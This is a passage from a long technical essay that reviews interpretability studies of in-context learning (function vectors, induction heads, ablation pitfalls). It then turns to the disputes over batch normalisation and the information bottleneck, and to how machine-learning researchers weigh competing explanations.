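In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) searched for heads that carry information about the task itself. For a task such as giving antonyms, they averaged each head's output over many antonym prompts. They then gave the model prompts with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the antonym prompts. If the head carries information about the task, the probability of the right antonym should rise.

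They repeated this for many tasks and kept the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, they kept 10 of 448. The sum of these heads' average outputs for one task is that task's function vector. Adding it to the model's internal state about a third of the way through the layers had these effects, averaged over six tasks:

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with it |
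|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J | No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | Shuffled answers | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | No examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Todd and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly when it had ten proper examples, so the figures measure how much of that ability the vector restored. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J had to continue a sentence about what a word means, it gave the antonym 55.2% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it.

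Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found something similar without picking out individual heads. Their prompts had the form "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, so that the model's internal state could not depend on "Corn", and recorded that state at the last arrow in a middle layer. Then they gave the model only "Corn →" and overwrote the arrow's state with the recorded one. Over 18 simple tasks, this kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the examples gave, while the model scored 10% to 20% with neither the examples nor the recorded state.

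They also inserted a task vector that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. The examples required the last item in a list, but the vector came from prompts that required the first, and the model gave the first item 78% of the time.

These insertions show that a single vector is enough to make a model do a task it has already learned. They do not show that the model needs the vector when it has real examples, because it might use the examples in another way. They also do not explain how the model builds the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

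### Yin and Steinhardt's comparison

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested both kinds of head in the same 12 models. Seven were Pythia models, four were GPT-2 and one was Llama 2, and they ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they fed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50, and measured how strongly the head attended to the token that induction would copy. For the function-vector score, they used Todd and colleagues' method, which measures how much a head's average output for a task raises the probability of the right answer in a prompt with shuffled answers. They classified the top 2% of heads on each score as induction heads and function-vector heads, respectively.

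In seven of the twelve models, no head was both an induction head and a function-vector head, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But in most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores could therefore also remove some that carry function vectors.

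Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of a model's attention heads by replacing each head's output with its average. They then tested the model on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads, with ten examples in each prompt. At first they ignored the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. Removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads hurt it even more.

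They then repeated the ablations with what they call exclusion, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

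This result counts against the prediction that removing induction heads would destroy in-context learning even if function-vector heads remained. However, the selection of heads favoured the function-vector explanation. Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads by their effect on answers in few-shot prompts (prompts with a few examples), then measured accuracy on the same kind of prompt. They chose induction heads by where those heads attend in random text. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing reduces this advantage but does not remove it. Exclusion also leaves in place the heads that score high on both measures, so it cannot show which function makes those heads important.

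Crosbie and Shutova (2024) had earlier reached a different conclusion in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They removed a few induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%, to near chance, and on language tasks the models lost most of the benefit of examples. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that perform both functions. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies used different models and partly different tasks, and continuing an abstract pattern may depend more on copying than naming an antonym does.

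### Two measures of in-context learning

Yin and Steinhardt also measured how their ablations affected the token-loss difference. By this measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The same ablations therefore favoured different explanations depending on how in-context learning was measured.

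Induction heads help a model predict repeated phrases, which are common in ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the opening of a Harry Potter book before and after induction heads formed. The model became better at completing "The Dursleys", a phrase that had already occurred. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

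The difference between two losses can also rise when a model gets worse. Suppose an ablation raises the loss on the 50th token from 3.0 to 3.3 and the loss on the 500th from 2.6 to 2.7. Both predictions are worse, but the difference grows from 0.4 to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues saw a similar effect in small attention-only models, where removing most of the heads that were not induction heads increased the measured in-context learning.

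Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the difference in token loss because it covers every way of using earlier text, though they knew that other researchers used the term to mean learning a task from examples. Few-shot accuracy is a more direct proxy for that narrower ability, so Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, which measure it, are more relevant there.

### Do function-vector heads begin as induction heads?

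Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through the training of the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores early on, which then declined, but no head changed in the other direction.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* offers two conjectures for why some heads' induction scores fall during training as they learn to carry function vectors. The first is that learning induction may help a head learn to carry function vectors, after which it abandons induction. This does not explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second is that these heads may combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall because they divide their attention. This has trouble explaining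 why function-vector heads with low induction scores matter so much.

Few-shot accuracy also began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads were strong. Function-vector heads may therefore explain how a fully trained model learns from examples, but not how that ability first develops.

To test whether induction is a necessary stage, researchers have to interfere with training. For *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model but gave it no training signal for any token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same text. These were 31.7% of all tokens, and excluding them removed most of the incentive to copy. They compared this model with a normally trained one on 34 tasks that require more than copying from the prompt, such as naming capitals.

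| | Ordinary training | Copying discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with an induction score above 80%, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Accuracy on ordinary prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Accuracy when no example has the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Function-vector heads still formed, and in-context learning still depended on them, so function vectors do not require the usual sudden growth of many strong induction heads. They may still require weak induction, since one strong induction head remained and the model could still copy to some extent. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens copied as well as the ordinary model, so the effect on copying came from which tokens Şahin and colleagues left out.

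The last row of the table favors the model that copies less, because a model that tends to repeat answers from the examples is bound to be wrong more often when the right answer is not among them. Accuracy was also low for both models, and the main comparison used only one training run of each, although a larger pair of models showed similar trends.

In the model that was discouraged from copying, the token-loss difference got worse during training, even as the model learned to do tasks from examples. At positions where copying could not predict the token, the two models had similar differences, and the ordinary model showed no sudden jump. This supports Yin and Steinhardt's view that the usual measure mostly reflects copying.

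Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, calculated when induction heads form in a simplified two-layer transformer. They proved that, under idealised conditions, training changes only 19 independent quantities, three of which grew large enough to matter. One links each label to the item before it, another links the question to the right label, and the last outputs that label. With only these three free to change, the time until an induction head forms grows as the square of the context length, so doubling the number of examples roughly quadruples that time.

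### Strategies that compete and help each other

In-context learning can also disappear as training continues. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a two-layer transformer. Each training prompt showed two labeled handwritten characters, then another image of one of them, which the network had to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either read the answer from the prompt or remember it.

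Singh and colleagues tested whether the network relied on memory or on the prompt by swapping the two labels in the prompt. Early in training, it followed the swapped labels, but later it gave the label it had learned for the character. It could do this only when that label appeared somewhere in the prompt, so its final strategy used both memory and the prompt. It recalled the character's label, found that label in the prompt and copied it.

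Both strategies used the same heads in the second layer to copy a label. The change happened in the first layer, where heads stopped carrying information from the previous token (step 1 of induction) and attended to their own positions instead. When Singh and colleagues put the second layer from the end of training into networks saved earlier, the networks behaved almost as they had before, except for those saved at the very start.

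Sharing the second layer with a strategy that used memory helped in-context learning develop. When labels changed from prompt to prompt, making memory useless, the network learned very slowly. It learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer of a network that had finished ordinary training. But the two strategies also competed for the first layer, and in-context learning did not emerge once the memory strategy had fully formed. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

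They could also make in-context learning last by using the identical image as the matching example in the prompt, instead of another drawing of the same character. This made the match easier, and the network kept using the prompt. The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer. But Yin and Steinhardt saw few-shot accuracy rise throughout training in the Pythia models, so in-context learning may disappear only on tasks that a model can also solve from memory.

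### Opposing heads and backup heads

Removing a whole group of heads can hide effects that cancel each other out. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models prompts with pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as whether the digits add up to more than 7. Wang selected heads that responded to the example labels, which is a somewhat different test from the one Todd and colleagues used. Some of these heads supported the right answer (Wang calls them writers), and others suppressed it (cancellers).

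In the smallest model, removing the writers lowered the log odds of the right answer by 0.25 on one family of rules, and removing the cancellers raised them by 0.29. Removing both groups left the log odds almost unchanged, so that test alone could suggest that none of these heads mattered. Removing only the cancellers increased accuracy in all six combinations of model and task, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The roles also depended on the task, since one group of cancellers supported correct answers when the task was to give antonyms.

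Removing an attention head can understate its importance, because a backup head may do the same job or other parts of the network may compensate. Yin and Steinhardt's result therefore shows that large models can still learn in context without most of their induction heads, but it doesn't show that those heads contribute nothing in an intact model.

A large drop in performance can also mislead. Olsson and colleagues point out that removing a head may shift the inputs to later neurons and stop them from working, even if the head had no meaningful role in the task.

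The damage an ablation does depends on what replaces the head's output. Suppose a head outputs 5 on every prompt, and later layers have adjusted to that constant. Replacing its output with zero could break those layers even though the head carries no information, while replacing it with its average would change nothing. The average must be taken over many different tasks, however. A function-vector head's average over antonym prompts helps make a model produce antonyms, so using that average would leave the task information in place.

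In Wang's experiments, setting the writers' outputs to zero lowered accuracy in every case, but replacing them with averages raised it on one of the two families of rules. A forum post, *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, describes an apparent one-head circuit that showed up with zeros but not with averages. It also cites a 2024 study by Li and Janson in which three common ablation methods gave results that differed by factors of 3 to 10. To guard against results that depended on the replacement, Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations with zeros and with the outputs of random other heads, and their main finding held.

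Even a reliable ablation shows only how much a component matters, not how it affects in-context learning, as Yang, Cho and Inoue note in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*. In the network Singh and colleagues studied, removing the second-layer heads would disable both strategies, because both need those heads to copy a label. Singh and colleagues therefore had to swap the labels in the prompt to tell the strategies apart.

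## Direct tests in the disputes over batch normalisation and the information bottleneck

Removing an attention head can disturb several functions at once, so the result may fit more than one explanation. In two older disputes, researchers could change the supposed cause more directly. One is about why batch normalisation speeds up training, and the other is about whether networks generalise because they discard information about their inputs.

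### Batch normalisation and shifting inputs

Networks usually train on small random batches of examples. Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced in *Batch Normalization*, rescales each neuron's values within a batch:

x̂ = (x − μ) / σ, then y = γx̂ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's values in that batch. Training adjusts γ and β, so the output can have another scale if that helps. Suppose four images give a neuron the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. Normalisation turns them into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If training then doubles the output of the earlier layers, the values become 4, 8, 12 and 16, but the normalised values stay the same.

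With batch normalisation, an image classifier reached its previous accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the gain to reduced internal covariate shift, the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs as the weights of earlier layers change. They argued that this shift slows training because each layer has to keep adjusting to a new input distribution.

The speed-up did not test this explanation, because batch normalisation has other effects. For example, Ioffe and Szegedy noted that it makes gradients depend less on the scale of the weights. Other researchers accepted the explanation and built on it. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) proposed a new method for removing the same shift.

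### Putting the shift back

Researchers could test the explanation because it named a property of the inputs that they could disturb while keeping the normalisation. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) did this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, using VGG, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. They added random noise to every output of each normalisation layer. The noise had a non-zero mean, and its distribution changed at every training step, so each layer's inputs kept shifting.

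The noisy network trained almost as fast as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much faster than the one without normalisation, even though the inputs to its layers were less stable than in either. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalised network from training at all, so the noise was strong enough to matter.

A defender of the original explanation could object that this noise fluctuates around a fixed average, whereas real training may push a layer's inputs steadily in one direction. A layer might tolerate the fluctuations and still struggle with a steady shift. Each normalisation layer can also correct some of the shift added before it.

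A second experiment partly answers this objection, because it measured the effect of real weight updates. Santurkar and colleagues calculated the gradient for one layer, updated all the layers before it, and calculated the gradient again. If batch normalisation protected layers from changes in earlier layers, the two gradients should have been more alike with it than without it. Instead, they differed about as much in the normalised networks as in the others, and often more. In a 25-layer network with no activation functions, the two gradients were nearly identical without normalisation and almost unrelated with it, although the normalised network trained far better.

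Together, the experiments are strong evidence that stable inputs are not the main reason for the speed-up, but they do not show that internal covariate shift is always harmless.

### A smoother loss surface

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, meaning that the loss and its gradient change more gradually as the weights change. A smoother loss can allow a higher learning rate. For example, if the loss is kw²/2, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the weight w by 1 − ηk. Training diverges when η exceeds 2/k, so reducing the curvature k to a tenth raises this limit tenfold.

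To test whether real networks behave this way, they moved along the gradient from many points in training and recorded how much the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed almost a hundred times less in networks with batch normalisation. They also proved a bound for a single normalisation layer. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to one neuron's m values in a batch, and ĝ the same gradient after adding normalisation. Then

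‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · [ ‖g‖² − (1·g)²/m − (x̂·g)²/m ]

The first subtracted term is the part of the gradient that would shift all m values equally, and the second is the part that would stretch them. Normalisation cancels both kinds of change, so neither can affect the loss. The factor in front reduces the gradient further only if σ is larger than γ. Santurkar and colleagues report that σ tends to be large in practice, but the bound allows a steeper loss where σ is small.

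The measurements and the theorem support the claim that batch normalisation smooths the loss. The claim that smoothness causes the faster training has weaker support, because Santurkar and colleagues never changed smoothness on its own. They also tried other ways of normalising, which made the inputs shift more than in an unnormalised network but still smoothed the loss and sped up training. This is further evidence against the covariate-shift account. It is consistent with the smoothness account, but any other effect that these methods share could also explain the faster training. Santurkar and colleagues cite work by Kohler and colleagues, who proved that separating the length of the weights from their direction, as batch normalisation does, speeds up training in some simple settings.

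To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would have to smooth the loss without normalising, or keep the normalisation and make the loss rougher.

Later work has mostly strengthened the link between normalisation and smoothness. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that normalisation can reduce the sharpness of the loss by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of normalisation layers. *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (2025) disputes a claim by Santurkar and colleagues that normalisation puts the starting weights closer to a good solution, but their case for smoothness does not depend on it.

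Textbooks still differ on why batch normalisation works. The main text of *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents it as a remedy for internal covariate shift. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the covariate-shift and smoothness explanations complementary, and smoothness the more directly testable. But so far the covariate-shift explanation has been tested more directly, and it did badly. *Stable Coresets via Posterior Sampling* (2025) says that theory does not yet fully explain why batch normalisation stabilises training.

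### Fitting first, compressing later

The second dispute is about mutual information, written I(X;T), which measures how many bits a layer's activity T reveals about the input X. If there are 4,096 equally likely inputs, a layer that distinguishes all of them carries 12 bits, and a layer that only divides them into two equal groups carries 1 bit. The information bottleneck, a method that Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, looks for the representation that minimises

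I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y)

where Y is the label. The best representation discards as much as possible about the input while keeping what helps to predict the label, and β sets the balance between the two.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, argued that ordinary training does something similar even though its objective doesn't require it. They trained 50 small networks to give yes-or-no answers to 12-bit patterns. The neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function whose output lies between −1 and 1. To estimate the information in each layer, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded the bin each neuron's output fell into.

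For the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the next thousands of passes, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these stages fitting and compression. They proposed that once few errors remain, the gradient is mostly noise from the random choice of batches, so the weights drift at random, and this drift erases details of the input that the task does not require. They believed this compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning.

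One of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own results did not fit that belief well. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the layers also lost information about the label during compression, and they attributed this overfitting largely to the compression.

### Testing each part of the theory

The theory included separate claims about when networks compress, what causes the compression and what it achieves. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues tested all three in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an updated version of their 2018 conference paper.

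"On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" (Saxe et al., 2018) first reproduced the two phases, fitting and compression, with the original code, then replaced the tanh activation function with ReLU, which has no upper limit. The compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. The same difference between tanh and ReLU appeared in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, with a different method of estimating information.

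A model with a single hidden neuron shows how binning can distort measurements of information. The neuron computes tanh(wx) for a normally distributed input x. Tanh never gives two different inputs the same output, so the neuron loses no information at any nonzero weight w. But when the experimenter sorts the output into 30 bins, the measured information depends on w. When w is 0.05, all the outputs are close to zero and fall into a few bins, so the binned output carries about 1.7 bits. When w is 1, the outputs spread across all the bins and carry about 4.9 bits. When w is 10, most outputs are close to −1 or 1, and the figure falls to about 2.0 bits. Training usually makes the weights grow, so a tanh network measured this way will seem to gain information and then lose it.

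Saxe and colleagues then looked for networks in which compression and generalisation came apart. They included linear networks, for which they could calculate the information exactly once they had assumed a fixed amount of noise. They found all four combinations:

| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| **Compressed** | tanh network in the original set-up | tanh network trained on 30% of the data |
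| **Did not compress** | ReLU network, linear network | another linear network |

Compression, as measured here, is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. It could still help in some networks.

To test whether noise from the random choice of batches causes compression, Saxe et al. trained networks on the whole dataset at every step, which removes that noise. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before, so the noise was not necessary for compression.

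Saxe and colleagues found support for part of the information bottleneck theory. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were pure noise. The network's information about the noise inputs rose at first and then fell, as the theory would suggest. But the fall happened while the network was still fitting the data, and its total information about the input did not decrease.

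### A quantity that cannot fall

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on OpenReview, where reviewers were publicly discussing the paper by Saxe and colleagues. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, quote the reply's title, "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", and its charge that "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". The reply included an example of a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression phase. Noshad and colleagues later found both phases in the disputed example with their own estimator.

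The two sides were now arguing about an auxiliary assumption, the choice of estimator, as the Duhem-Quine objection would predict. But a better estimator could not have settled the dispute. Geiger (2020) explains in a review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, that the true mutual information in an ordinary network is either infinite or constant. If the inputs vary continuously, a layer with an activation function such as tanh carries infinite information about them. If the inputs are a finite dataset, almost any network gives each one a slightly different internal state, so the information stays the same throughout training, at 12 bits for 4,096 inputs.

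A fall in the estimate must therefore come from the bins or from noise the researcher adds for the calculation. Geiger concludes that such plots often show geometric compression, in which a layer's responses to different inputs shrink or cluster together. That may be worth studying, but it is a different claim from the original.

Geiger tabulated 20 lines of work, of which six found compression, five did not and nine had mixed results. One of the five that did not find it was by Shwartz-Ziv himself, with Alemi. Geiger judged the evidence for a causal link between compression and generalisation less convincing than the evidence against it.

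Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the estimation problem by rounding every neuron's output to one of 256 values during training. Because the rounding was part of the network's computation, they could calculate the information exactly. On the original task, the output layer compressed in every network. Only the last hidden layer compressed in the tanh networks, and no hidden layer did in the ReLU networks. Compression in tanh networks can therefore be real when the network itself has limited precision. The result also confirms Saxe and colleagues' claim that compression depends on the activation function.

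The method was less useful for more capable networks. On handwritten digits, a ReLU network with a two-neuron bottleneck layer showed slight compression but reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks scored above 95%, and almost all their layers kept the maximum possible information throughout training. Lorenzen and colleagues said they had hoped to resolve the controversy but had not.

### The information bottleneck in 2025 and 2026

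Researchers still find compression in some networks and not in others. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a study by Gabrié and colleagues in which even ReLU networks could compress if the task mixed relevant and irrelevant information.

The link between compression and generalisation looks no more reliable. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) studied networks whose neurons have only two possible outputs, which keeps the information in each layer finite. Less information about the input was associated with higher accuracy in some combinations of network and dataset and with lower accuracy in others, often strongly in both cases. Researchers can't simply measure geometric compression instead, because Adilova and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* that its correlation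 with information compression reversed under some training settings. They suspect that an unknown third factor affects both.

Other researchers have kept the two phases but changed the theory behind them. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) traces both grokking and the compression phase to neural collapse, a late stage of training in which a network's representations of each class cluster around their average. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) redefines the quantity that networks are supposed to minimise, and finds compression phases where the standard measure shows none. Defenders of the new definition still have to show that compression, so defined, makes networks generalise.

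The information bottleneck has held up better as a training method. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, adds a penalty that pushes a network to discard irrelevant information. Such a penalty can be useful even if ordinary networks never compress by themselves. It also lets researchers vary compression deliberately, which they could not do in the original experiments. If they did this in networks with finite information and kept the fit to the training data equal, a change in test accuracy would be much better evidence that compression affects accuracy than the correlations available so far.

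## How the research community weighs explanations

A 2026 textbook still explains batch normalisation by internal covariate shift, eight years after Santurkar and colleagues published strong evidence against that explanation. No organisation rules on why neural networks behave as they do, so an explanation can stay in use as long as people repeat it. Researchers record their judgements in peer reviews, conference honours, surveys, citations and public comments. These records show what people praised, used or criticised, but readers usually have to infer whether those people also believed it.

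### What reviewers ask

NeurIPS published its three reviews of the 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues on non-robust features. One reviewer praised a "thought-provoking perspective" and a "very creative and thorough set of experiments". Another liked the contribution but complained that the main text was hard to follow without the appendices. According to the conference's summary, the reviewers agreed early on the paper's "merits and originality", which does not mean they agreed that its explanation was right.

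Two of the reviewers' questions concerned the explanation. The paper stated that vulnerability comes from non-robust features and is not inherently tied to standard training. One reviewer asked whether some training methods might be prone to producing such features, and compared this to the chicken-and-egg problem. Another asked how much the relabelling results depended on the size of the perturbation. Later experiments that varied the training method and the perturbation budget showed that both questions mattered.

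After the rebuttal, two reviewers raised their scores by a point and the third made no change. None had asked for an experiment that could separate the features account from a rival, or for an estimate of how much vulnerability that account explained. The objections about leaked robust features and perturbations that do not transfer came from the commenters in *Distill*, who ran their own experiments. Conference reviewers rarely have time to do so. They also have to decide whether a paper deserves publication, and good experiments can justify publishing it even if its explanation later fails.

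Conference honours are no better at showing which explanation is right. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, received 4,955 submissions in 2023, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2023 Venue Overview*. It accepted 1,575, marking 280 as "top 25%" (fewer than 6% of submissions, despite the name) and 91 as "top 5%". The study of in-context learning by Akyürek and colleagues was marked "top 5%". Two papers on grokking were marked "top 25%". In one, Nanda and colleagues found the Fourier algorithm in a grokked network. The other, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's *Omnigrok*, attributes the delay in generalisation to the weight norm. The two papers emphasise different causes, though both may be right, and the conference did not have to choose between them.

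Public comments sometimes give reasons that a score leaves out. In a review of *A mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking*, the forum post that preceded the conference paper, Nanda wrote that its main impact was proving that researchers can reverse-engineer a trained network at all, and that people often overrate the work. Nanda also thought grokking was a lucky choice, because people already cared about it and the network was unusually easy to interpret. Much of the paper's reputation may therefore rest on its method rather than its explanation of the delay.

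A commenter on *Paper summary: Omnigrok* had assumed, before reading about grokking there, that networks generally memorise first because training finds memorised solutions more easily. The commenter called it "a big update" that the size of the starting weights mattered so much. An experiment that varied the supposed cause rightly persuaded this reader, but one comment is little evidence of how often this happens.

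### What citations and surveys leave out

In March 2026, the website Paper Digest ranked the paper by Ilyas and colleagues 11th in influence among all NeurIPS 2019 papers. This is good evidence that people use or discuss the paper, but poor evidence that they agree with it, because citation counts include papers that attack the features account as well as papers that build on it.

Surveys and later papers are more informative because they have to describe the rival explanations, but they can leave some out. Bertolotti and Cazzola's survey of grokking omits the circuit-efficiency account. Yet *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) reports confirming four new predictions of that account. Besides ungrokking, these included semi-grokking, in which test accuracy rises late but only part of the way. Few accounts of grokking have passed a comparable test, so the omission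 is no sign that the circuit-efficiency account failed.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe the information-theoretic view, on which networks generalise by compressing what they learn. They cite Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby among its sources, call it insightful and expect something like it to hold. Their description covers ideas beyond the compression phase, including compression into the weights, but it does not mention the experiments of Saxe and colleagues. A newcomer who read only that passage would not learn that the original claim is in serious doubt.

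Critics can also describe an opposing view in terms that fit only some of the work behind it. Shen and colleagues say that earlier work explaining in-context learning as gradient descent made "limiting assumptions", mainly that researchers had trained the models specifically to learn in context. That is true of the studies of small regression models, but not of Dai and colleagues' tests of ordinary language models.

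### Tools, datasets and slogans

Many suspect that an explanation spreads when it comes with something people can use or remember. The dispute over adversarial examples includes a case of each.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced their linear explanation of adversarial examples together with the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient calculation per image and so is fast enough to produce adversarial examples throughout training. This method and PGD became standard tools, but researchers can use them without accepting the explanation. Gorton and Lewis, for example, attacked their toy models with a single gradient step while arguing that superposition causes adversarial examples. The method certainly kept researchers referring to the paper, but it is much less clear whether it also persuaded them that the linear explanation is right.

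Ilyas and colleagues released their altered training sets so others could train on them directly, but the method for making them seems to have mattered more than the sets themselves. Goh and Nakkiran wrote new code for it, Li and colleagues applied it to other training methods, and Kumano and colleagues proved theorems about it. Critics and supporters therefore shared an experiment, which the critics used to narrow the original claim. Providing such an experiment is a better reason for an explanation to attract attention than convenience alone.

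The slogan came from the title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a play on an old programmers' joke. Nakkiran answered with *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Li and colleagues with *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, and Gorton and Lewis replaced "features" with "superposition". The phrase has clearly spread, but all three papers repeat it to dispute or replace the original claim, so its spread doesn't measure how many researchers believe that claim.

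A paper's title can also be stronger than its claims. In the abstract of *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald and colleagues suggest only that training transformers is "closely related to" a form of gradient-based learning. Commenting on a forum summary of the paper, von Oswald agreed that they had explained the inner workings only of models made of attention layers, and said they had tried to claim this only for the simple problems they studied. Shen and colleagues turned the title into a question, and a forum critic went further with a post titled *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*. People who saw only the titles would think the two sides disagreed about more than they did.

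Batch normalisation is the best support for this suspicion. Practitioners adopted the method because it worked, and many repeated Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation along with it. Superposition may be gaining acceptance in a similar way. In the discussion below *Quick Paper Review*, a forum review of the paper by Simon and colleagues, the reviewer argues that toy models of superposition have been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading AI company uses variants of sparse autoencoders in production. Such use, if confirmed, would be a reason to take superposition seriously as a description of networks, but not evidence that it causes adversarial examples.

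These cases are all famous, so they cannot show that a tool or slogan caused an explanation to catch on. A proper test would include explanations that did not catch on, and would sort the papers citing each explanation by whether they use its method, repeat its claim or dispute it.

### Speculation, missing tests and shifting standards

In their 2018 essay *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained that papers often fail to separate explanation from speculation. One of their examples was internal covariate shift, which Ioffe and Szegedy had presented as an established fact without defining it precisely enough to test. Ali Rahimi had made a similar complaint in a 2017 prize lecture, in which he compared machine learning to alchemy. Speculation is harmless if readers can recognise it, but researchers who mistake it for a result build on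 it, as some did with internal covariate shift.

Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, were more concerned with the order of work. They wrote that papers very rarely state a hypothesis before the experiment and then test it statistically. Instead, researchers practise "explorimentation", or poking around to see what happens. Forde and Paganini recommended borrowing methods from particle physics. Suppose a theory predicts how much a new activation function should help. The experimenter then writes

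performance = baseline + μ × predicted improvement

and estimates μ. A value of 1 means the theory was right about the size of the effect, and 0 means there was no effect. Other choices, such as the dataset, the optimiser and the random start, also change performance. Physicists call these nuisance parameters, written ν, and measure them separately. They then look for the values that make both sets of data most likely:

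L(μ, ν) = P(x; μ, ν) · P(z; ν)

Here x is the result of the main experiment and z is the separate data on the nuisance parameters. If the predicted gain is two points of accuracy and the network gains two, the best estimate of μ is 1. But if accuracy also varies by three points between reasonable learning rates, a μ of 0 fits nearly as well. Forde and Paganini suspected that the same was true of many published improvements.

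Chance variation between training runs also makes explanations harder to judge. Şahin and colleagues trained each model only once for their main comparison, so it could not show how much the results vary by chance. Truong and colleagues used 16 random starts at each weight norm, which makes the differences in delay they found hard to attribute to chance.

Forde and Paganini also proposed a workshop for registered reports, in which reviewers accept a study based on its hypothesis and methods before anyone knows the result. They cite an analysis of 127 such reports in biomedicine and psychology, of which 61% had negative results. Varma and colleagues' confirmed predictions show that researchers do test hypotheses about grokking. But when a paper presents its predictions and results together, readers have to trust that the predictions came first. Registering the predictions in advance would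 remove that doubt.

*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) makes a deeper criticism, which concerns the standards themselves. It examines how one type of model displaces another. In 2012 AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's, and researchers often date the rise of deep learning to that win. Yet neural networks from one Swiss institute had won four other vision contests in the preceding 16 months without the same effect.

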